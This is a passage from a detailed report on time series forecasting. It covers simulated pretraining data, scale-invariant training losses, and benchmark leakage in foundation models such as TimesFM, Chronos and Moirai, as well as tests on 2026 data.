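| Automatic ARIMA | Each test series' own history | 0.096 | 0.843 |
| N-BEATS | SarSim0 | 0.096 | 0.869 |
| PatchTST | SarSim0 | 0.097 | 0.877 |
| Single block of N-BEATS | SarSim0 | 0.109 | 0.982 |
| N-BEATS | ForecastPFN simulator | 0.113 | 0.979 |
| N-BEATS | KernelSynth simulator | 0.116 | 1.033 |

N-BEATS, trained only on series simulated by SarSim0, matched ARIMA on sCRPS and was 3% worse on MASE. It did better with SarSim0's series than with those from two older simulators, ForecastPFN and KernelSynth. The comparison with ForecastPFN is fair because the training settings were the same. KernelSynth is so slow that the researchers could generate only 10 million series with it, so the higher errors with its series may partly come from a lack of variety.

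The same architecture scored 0.108 after training on retail and artificial data. Both studies appear to use the same weighting, since ARIMA's group scores in the retail study also average 0.096 when weighted by the number of series. The simulated data therefore seem to have worked better than over a billion real series. However, the network in the simulation study was much wider and accepted up to 4,096 past values instead of 48, which may explain some of the gain. SarSim0 also mixes many seasonal periods, so mixing them need not ruin a network's forecasts.

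*Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* uses a baseline that is easier to beat than the one in the retail study. It compares its networks with ARIMA but not with the four-method average, which has a weighted sCRPS of about 0.094, slightly better than any of the networks trained on simulated data.

The size-weighted averages also provide almost no evidence about Tourism. The GIFT-Eval benchmark reports separate results for M4's yearly and quarterly series, as fractions of the seasonal naive forecast's score. N-BEATS and ARIMA were practically level on both, with N-BEATS scoring 0.963 to ARIMA's 0.948 on the yearly series and 0.827 to 0.832 on the quarterly series.

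The network had a much larger advantage on GIFT-Eval as a whole, which also covers energy, transport, sales and computer systems. Its sCRPS was 0.602 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, compared with 0.912 times for ARIMA. Many of these series have observations every few minutes or seconds, and ARIMA did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on the data from computer systems. A better local method for such data would probably narrow the gap.

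Tests that left out parts of the simulator suggest that the best simulated data depend on which series are being forecast. Leaving out the combinations of two series raised the MASE of N-BEATS from 0.869 to 0.941 on the four competition collections. Leaving out the noise lowered it slightly, to 0.860, but made the forecasts a little worse on GIFT-Eval. This difference makes sense because the competition series are mostly smooth and contain few bursts.

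Tuning the simulator to a familiar benchmark is unlikely to explain N-BEATS's accuracy. When the researchers changed several of SarSim0's settings and retrained N-BEATS each time, its MASE stayed between 0.866 and 0.876. SarSim0's designers did, however, choose seasonal periods that are common in real data. The researchers also looked for monthly M4 series unlike anything SarSim0 produces. These mostly had sudden changes of level, isolated spikes or irregular calendar effects, so a network trained on the simulator may handle them badly.

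### Large series can dominate training

Large differences in scale between the training series may also cause weak results. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues, 2026) shows that scaling the inputs doesn't fully solve this problem.

Most networks divide each input window by some measure of its size, $b$, such as its standard deviation. Many then convert the forecast back to the original units before calculating the training loss. For a loss that grows with the $p$-th power of the error, this gives

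$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} = b^p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}}$$

The adjustments to the network's parameters grow by the same factor. Suppose a region and a small inn have the same seasonal pattern, but the region sells 1,000 times as many nights. If the network makes the same relative error on both, the region has 1,000 times as much influence under absolute error ($p=1$) and a million times as much under squared error ($p=2$). Scaling the actual future values too, and calculating the loss on the scaled values, fixes this and usually requires changing one line of code.

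In a test with three artificial waves of different sizes, the network learned the largest about 50 times faster than the smallest when the loss was in original units. A more adaptive training algorithm reduced the difference to about tenfold. With scaled values, the network learned all three at a similar pace.

Stepka and colleagues classified 24 foundation models and found that 14 compute the training loss in original units, seven compute it on scaled values and three are unclear. The count of 14 somewhat overstates how many models are affected, because at least two of them use a likelihood loss for which this choice makes no difference to training.

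They then trained four architectures from scratch with each kind of loss. The training data included earlier parts of M1, M3, M4 and Tourism, so this was not a test on outside data. The table gives each architecture's MASE when trained with the loss in original units (before the arrow) and with the scaled loss (after it).

| Architecture | M3 | M4 | Tourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.963 → 1.608 | 2.294 → 1.845 | 2.816 → 2.350 |
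| Moirai-2.0 | 1.800 → 1.621 | 1.986 → 1.879 | 2.564 → 2.316 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 2.573 → 2.233 | 3.208 → 2.661 | 4.108 → 3.820 |
| PatchTST | 4.840 → 2.041 | 4.555 → 2.235 | 3.123 → 2.509 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.764 | 2.057 | 2.412 |

The scaled loss improved every architecture's forecasts on every collection, but TimesFM-2.5 and PatchTST still did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on all three. These are small networks with fairly short training, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurate the released models with the same names are.

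Stepka and colleagues left out training series with fewer than 72 values, which excluded all of Tourism's yearly series. Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0 still beat the naive forecast on those series by 13% and 15%. Most monthly Tourism series and many quarterly ones were long enough to include, but all four networks had a higher MASE than the seasonal naive forecast on both groups. Training on data from the target collection was evidently not enough for these networks to forecast its seasonal patterns well. However, Chronos-2 beat the seasonal naive forecast on quantile loss, which gives large series more weight.

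The pretraining experiment has no statistical baseline stronger than seasonal naive, but *MetaARIMA* can supply one. The seasonal naive scores in the two studies match to three decimals on four frequency groups, so both studies almost certainly ran the same test on those groups. The table compares the best network with the best of automatic ARIMA, ETS and Theta.

| MASE | Seasonal naive | Best local method | Best network with scaled loss |
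|---|---|---|---|
| M1 yearly | 4.894 | 3.659 (Theta) | 4.124 (Chronos-2) |
| M1 quarterly | 2.078 | 1.661 (ETS) | 1.814 (Moirai-2.0) |
| M3 quarterly | 1.425 | 1.119 (Theta) | 1.255 (Moirai-2.0) |
| Tourism quarterly | 1.699 | 1.599 (ETS) | 1.868 (Chronos-2) |

The networks' errors are 9% to 17% higher than those of the local methods, even with the better loss.

It is also unclear whether this problem contributed to the poor results after pretraining on retail data. Olivares and colleagues mainly used the NeuralForecast software library, which Stepka and colleagues list as already using scaled values for the quantile loss.

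The scaled loss helps much less when the training data are less varied. When Stepka and colleagues trained five architectures on the competition data alone, with one network for each frequency, it reduced MASE by only 1.9% on average. The best of these networks beat both ETS and ARIMA on M1 and M4 but did worse than the better of the two on M3, and none of them beat the best simple baseline on Tourism.

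## When a model has already seen the benchmark

A foundation model may forecast M4 accurately because it has learned how such series behave in general, or because M4 was in its training data. Researchers call the second case leakage. Leakage is direct if the model trained on the test series themselves, and indirect if it trained on related series that cover the same period as the test.

Old public collections such as M3, M4 and Tourism are exposed to both kinds of leakage. It is unknown how much this leakage improves scores on them, because the studies that measure its effect use other data.

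### Why old public collections are exposed

Developers take much of their training data from public archives. One of these, the Monash archive, includes M3, M4 and Tourism, so developers who train a model on the whole archive also train it on these datasets unless they remove them first.

It is hard to identify which data to remove. *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025, an updated version of *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*) gives the example of a dataset called "Solar". The training data for Chronos include solar power from every US state, while the GIFT-Eval benchmark tests models only on data from Alabama, mostly at different sampling intervals. The developers of TiRex, another foundation model, could not easily verify whether the data were the same, so they left the dataset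 out.

Indirect leakage is even harder to avoid. Suppose a model trains on a country's air passenger numbers up to 2015 and is then tested on hotel nights in the same country in 2008 and 2009. Its training data doesn't include the hotel series, but it does include series that fell in the same recession. Meyer and colleagues argue that training on the same data at a different sampling interval should also count as indirect leakage, for example when a model trains on monthly visitor numbers and forecasts the yearly totals.

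The test periods in M3 and Tourism ended long before developers collected the training data for today's models, so almost any large training set covers them. Older experiments that transfer from M4 to M3 or Tourism have the same problem, because M4's organisers drew its series in December 2017 and many of those series probably cover the years that M3 and Tourism use for testing. N-BEATS receives no dates, which makes the overlap harder to exploit, but it could still learn which patterns tended to come before a downturn. Transfer from M3 to M4 is less affected because M3 contains nothing later than 2000.

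### Which models trained on these collections

Meyer and colleagues checked how the papers on 22 foundation models used 401 datasets. Only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. The researchers found no sign that any developer had tested a model on its own training data. Comparing several models is still a problem, because one model's test set is often part of another's training set.

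*A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, lists M4 at every sampling interval in the model's training data. *Time-MoE* (2024) also lists M4 in its training data. The model cards for newer versions of TimesFM name a collection of datasets without listing its contents.

| Model | M4 in the training data? | M3 or Tourism named? |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM, first version | Yes, all six frequency groups | No |
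| Time-MoE | Yes, some series from all six groups | Not checked |
| Chronos-Bolt | Yes, according to researchers who tested it | Not checked |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Not named, probably excluded | No |
| TimesFM-3 | Not named, probably excluded | No |

Google Research says it trained TimesFM-2.5 on GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial time series. Its *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists the same sources for TimesFM-3, excluding any datasets that overlap with another benchmark, fev-bench. GIFT-Eval uses M4 as test data and keeps its pretraining collection separate, so the collection probably doesn't include M4. Either model may have trained on M3 or Tourism if the collection includes them.

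The amount of overlap behind a "yes" in the table can vary widely. Time-MoE's training data include 30,126 of M4's 48,000 monthly series but only 106 of its 23,000 yearly ones. Direct leakage could therefore affect its monthly scores on M4 but hardly affect its yearly ones.

It also matters whether the model trained on the test values or only on the histories. TimesFM seems to have trained only on the histories, at least for M4's hourly data. The 414 hourly series contain about 373,400 values in total. Removing the 48 test values from each series leaves about 353,500, the number the TimesFM paper reports.

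If so, TimesFM did not train on the test values. But its M4 score still doesn't measure transfer to a new dataset, because the model trained on earlier values of the same series. The score can fairly be compared with that of N-BEATS trained on M4, but not with that of a model trained without any M4 data.

Leaderboards have begun to account for direct leakage. IBM Research, for example, reports its models' rank on the GIFT-Eval leaderboard among entries "without data leakage".

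### The search for shared series

Oreshkin and colleagues checked their transfer experiments by searching the source data for the test series. For each target series, they took the test values and the same number of values just before them, which gives 36 values for a monthly M4 series. They then compared this sequence with every stretch of the same length in the source data.

The only exact matches found were 3 yearly, 34 quarterly and 195 monthly sequences shared by M4 and FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis data. Forecasting all 232 perfectly after training on FRED would have lowered N-BEATS's average error on M4 by only about 0.03 percentage points. For leakage to explain its lead of just under 0.3 points over the best single statistical method in the M4 competition, N-BEATS would have had to forecast roughly 2,400 leaked series perfectly.

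That is about ten times as many as the search found, but an exact search can miss a lot:

- **Rescaled copies.** These do occur in practice. Meyer and colleagues found a dataset in the Monash archive that was part of another one divided by 1,000.
- **Revised figures.** Oreshkin and colleagues downloaded the FRED values as first published. Statistical agencies often revise their figures later, and a revised copy in M4 would not match.
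- **Partial copies.** All 36 values have to match. If the source series stopped six months before the end of the test period, the network could have trained on 12 of the 18 test months without the search finding it.
- **Related series.** Employment in two neighbouring states may rise and fall together without a single value in common.

The first gap is the easiest to close, by rescaling every sequence before comparing it. This would work well for long or irregular series but less well for short, smooth ones. A yearly M4 sequence has only 12 values, and many unrelated series that grow steadily would look almost identical after rescaling, so somebody would have to check the candidate matches by hand.

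### How much related series can help

Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodrigo and Ortiz trained two models on the same series of bus, train and road traffic in Madrid. The first model's training data stopped at the start of the test period, while the second's ran to the end of it. Both models then forecast the number of metro passengers, which neither had trained on. The second model's mean absolute error was 43% lower.

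This is close to the worst case, because nearly all the training series were strongly related to the metro series. In a large training set, the related series would be a tiny share of the data. To test a case closer to this, Meyer and colleagues trained a small transformer on 484 series and used it to forecast the S&P 500, the main US share index, in 2020. Only seven of the training series were share indexes, and they covered other markets or were a different US index. In one version, these seven series ended in December 2019, before the pandemic crash, and in the other they ran through 2020.

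Up to 1 May 2020, the later data reduced the average error by about 12%, from 217 index points to 190, and helped in eight of ten runs. After 1 May, they made almost no difference on average, with errors of 108.7 and 108.3.

The effect during the crash is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The ten runs give a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 50 points for the average gain of 27, and they all forecast the same series through the same crash. The reason for the gain is also unclear. The version without leakage had trained on share prices only from 2015 to 2019, a period with no comparable crash, so the other version may have done better because it had trained on any crash at all rather than on this particular one. The comparison would have been fairer if the first version had also trained on an older crash, such as that of 2008.

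### Retraining Moirai without the leaked data

Aksu and colleagues, who developed GIFT-Eval, compared two versions of the foundation model Moirai. The original's training data had about 0.1% overlap with the benchmark, and they trained the second version on a new collection with none.

Meyer and colleagues calculate from these results that the original's MAPE was on average 8 percentage points lower at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long ones. The gap also grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest model to 34 for the largest, which fits the idea that larger models memorise more.

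These averages are unreliable. In the table they are calculated from, the short- and medium-horizon results for one dataset are identical to the medium- and long-horizon results for another, which looks like a copying error. The effect of leakage also varies a lot between datasets. On five-minute road traffic in Seattle, the largest model had a medium-horizon MAPE of 33% with leakage and 85% without. On taxi traffic in Shenzhen, the version with leakage was worse in four of nine comparisons.

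The two versions also trained on different collections, so some of the gap may come from data unrelated to the benchmark. Meyer and colleagues write that the original had trained on test data, but Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) write in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* that it had trained on the benchmark's training splits. If the second account is right, the model had seen the histories of the test series but not the values to be forecast, as was apparently also the case for TimesFM with M4's hourly series.

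### A limit on the effect for rain gauges

Yang and colleagues looked for a dataset with one part in a model's training data and a very similar part outside it, and found one in daily rainfall records from the United States. Chronos's training data included one set of rain gauges but not others in the same national network, which were typically about 39 km from the nearest included gauge.

They took about 300 windows dated between 2010 and 2014 from each group, each with 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast. After converting the units, they matched 299 of the 300 windows in the first group value by value with the released training files and dropped the remaining one.

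MASE was useless for this comparison. It rains on only about 27% of the days, so the middle of the model's forecast distribution is zero on most days, whether or not the model has seen the data. A forecast of zero every day gives the same MASE as the model. They used cross-entropy instead, which depends on the probability $p_i$ that the model gave to each value that occurred:

$$\text{CE} = -\sum_i \log p_i$$

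A model that has memorised a window should give the actual values a high probability, and so have a low cross-entropy. But Chronos had a slightly higher cross-entropy on the gauges it had trained on than on the others. The same was true of five versions of other models that had apparently trained on neither group, so rainfall at the gauges Chronos trained on is probably just harder to forecast.

To allow for this, Yang and colleagues adjusted for how much rain fell in the forecast period relative to the usual day-to-day change. After the adjustment, the cross-entropy of the 46-million-parameter version of Chronos was 3.15 lower on the unseen gauges than on the gauges in its training data, with a 95% interval from 12.89 lower to 6.46 higher. The largest benefit of leakage still compatible with the data is therefore 6.46, or 4.8% of the average cross-entropy on the unseen gauges (134.65). A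 benefit of that size would mean that the model gave about 10% more probability to the actual values, as a geometric mean across the days of the forecast period.

The limit was between 4.8% and 5.2% for four sizes of Chronos, and up to 5.7% when the calculation allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms. The study could have reliably detected only a benefit of 11.5% or more, so the limit is lower than that partly because the observed difference was in the opposite direction from a benefit. The limit also doesn't cover indirect leakage, because Chronos had trained on other records of the same weather, which would have helped it with both groups.

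### How often a model has to see a series

Yang and colleagues then created leakage on purpose by putting copies of some rainfall windows into a training set and training existing models further on it. They checked whether the models improved more on those windows than on unseen ones. They also tried near-duplicates and blends of a window with another series. The table gives the smallest number of exposures at which they detected an effect in the main experiment.

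| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Chronos, two sizes | 20 | None up to 320 | None up to 320 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None up to 320 | Only at 10 |
| Moirai, small version | None up to 320 | None up to 320 | None up to 320 |

Lag-Llama's result for blends at 10 exposures did not recur with more exposures, so it may be due to chance. The models also trained at different learning rates, so comparisons between them are rough.

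In its original training, Chronos saw each day of the rainfall records only about once, and it had only about a 1 in 550 chance of seeing a given 576-day window in full. That would explain why the researchers found no benefit from leakage. In a finer experiment with the largest Chronos and one version of TimesFM, they detected no effect after a single exposure.

These thresholds are probably too low for normal training. The planted copies made up 19% of the training set and came last in training, whereas a real training set would mix them with millions of other series. TimesFM still deserves more caution than Chronos, because its original training went through the data several times and it also learned from near-duplicates.

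The results may not apply to M4, because its short series could be easier to memorise than the rainfall records. A rainfall record covers decades, so a model that trains on randomly chosen windows rarely gets the same one twice. An average yearly series in M4 is short enough to fit into a single window, so the model may get almost exactly the same numbers each time it trains on that series.

### Why the estimates differ

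The results range from almost no effect to errors less than half as large, but they are compatible because the studies measured different things. The crash experiment tested related series, and share prices are so hard to forecast from their own past that even a little outside information helps. The rainfall study tested exact copies that the model had seen only about once. The Moirai comparison changed the whole training set. Some studies used percentage errors and others cross-entropy, and a 5% change in one isn't equivalent to a 5% change in the other.

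None of them measured the effect on M3, M4 or Tourism. Researchers could measure it on M4 by training the same architecture twice on the same large dataset, once with M4 added and once without it, and comparing the two versions on M4's test values. A third version, trained with M4's histories but not its test values, would separate the benefit of training on the test values from the benefit of training on the histories.

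### Tests on data from 2026

Meyer and colleagues want benchmarks to use data that no model could have trained on, with every test value dated after the last training value of any model in the comparison. This would rule out both kinds of leakage.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, ran such a test by giving 13 methods the data up to 1 January 2026 and scoring their forecasts of the later data. Four of the methods were local, three were trained on the dataset being forecast, and six were pretrained models used without retraining. The table gives the lowest MASE for each type.

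| Data | Local | Trained on the dataset | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

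Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the methods on each series and compared the average ranks. Pretrained models ranked first in five of the seven groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, though several pretrained models were statistically indistinguishable from it. On exchange rates, all the methods, including the seasonal naive forecast, were statistically indistinguishable.

The pretrained models' lead on air quality almost disappears against N-BEATS trained on the same data. A firm could therefore get nearly the same accuracy by training its own network if it had hundreds of similar series, but not if it had only a few.

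The pretrained models were also overconfident. Their 80% prediction intervals usually contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes, and Moirai-2's contained about 71% on average. Theta's contained 89%, so they were too wide.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi write that every model in their test was released before 2026, but Jain and Sen (2026) announced TimesFM-3, one of those models, on 31 August 2026. TimesFM-3 probably still didn't see the test data in training, because the dated sources on its model card end in 2022 and 2023. But this conclusion relies on Google's description of the training data, and the test was meant to avoid relying on such descriptions by using release dates.

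Other tests on recent data give mixed results. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas forecast hourly electricity use in Poland in 2024 and 2025 in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*. The best pretrained models had an sMAPE of about 4% at twelve hours ahead, compared with 14% for ARIMA. But their ARIMA model had a fixed form, and they did not test Theta or the seasonal naive forecast. Electricity use has a strong daily pattern, so weak baselines may explain much of why these results differ from Moghadasi and Ghaderi's results on Danish electricity data. Some of the models may also be newer than part of the data.

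*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested TimesFM-3 on data closer to M3 and M4. On 101 macroeconomic series with values later than the model's documented training data, it found no statistically significant difference between TimesFM-3 and the classical methods. The sample is small, so the test could have missed a modest difference, but a large advantage for the pretrained model seems unlikely.

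Another test avoided leakage by using 7,200 artificial series generated from nine known processes. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and series length, whereas every classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. The classical methods did worst when they had only two seasonal cycles of data. With four or more cycles from a seasonal ARIMA process, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. These results are for forecasts 12 steps ahead. At longer horizons TimesFM-3 was less reliable, and it forecast a decline for series that had levelled off. Its training data also included artificial series, so it may have been trained on the same types of process, though not on these particular series.

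### Is a later test period a new domain?

A model trained on Wikipedia page views up to 2023 may have learned how page views usually behave, even though it cannot have memorised those of 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that this explains why pretrained models gained most on Wikipedia data, which make up much of TimesFM's training data.

To test this, they ranked the six pretrained models from best to worst on each series, so that a series that was hard for all of them could not distort the result. On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia data, but only 0.09 places better on the other data. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it's small.

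The individual models' scores suggest that TimesFM's prior exposure to Wikipedia data explains little of the overall gain. On daily page views, TimesFM-3's error was 26% lower than the best local method's, and Chronos-2's was 21% lower. On weekly data the reductions were 28% and 26%, and on monthly data both were about 17%. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't establish how much Wikipedia data Chronos-2 trained on. If it trained on little, prior exposure can explain only a few points of TimesFM-3's lead over local methods, but if it trained on a lot, the comparison can't separate exposure from other causes.

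Another possible explanation is that TimesFM's architecture suits series with sudden bursts of attention. The local methods were also at a disadvantage on weekly data, because they were set up without a yearly season to keep the computation manageable, while the pretrained models could use any yearly pattern in the history.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi also report that the strength of the seasonal pattern does not explain where pretrained models gain most. The evidence is weak because they have only seven groups and their measure of seasonality could not detect a yearly pattern in the weekly data.

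Their general point is still right, though their evidence for it is modest. A later test period rules out memorised answers, but the model may still have trained on the same subject. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. A company that forecasts web traffic benefits if its model has trained on web traffic, and Yang and colleagues note that the purpose of pretraining is to learn a domain. But researchers who want to know whether a model transfers to a different domain need test data from a subject it has not trained on, and they can only choose such data if developers disclose their training data.
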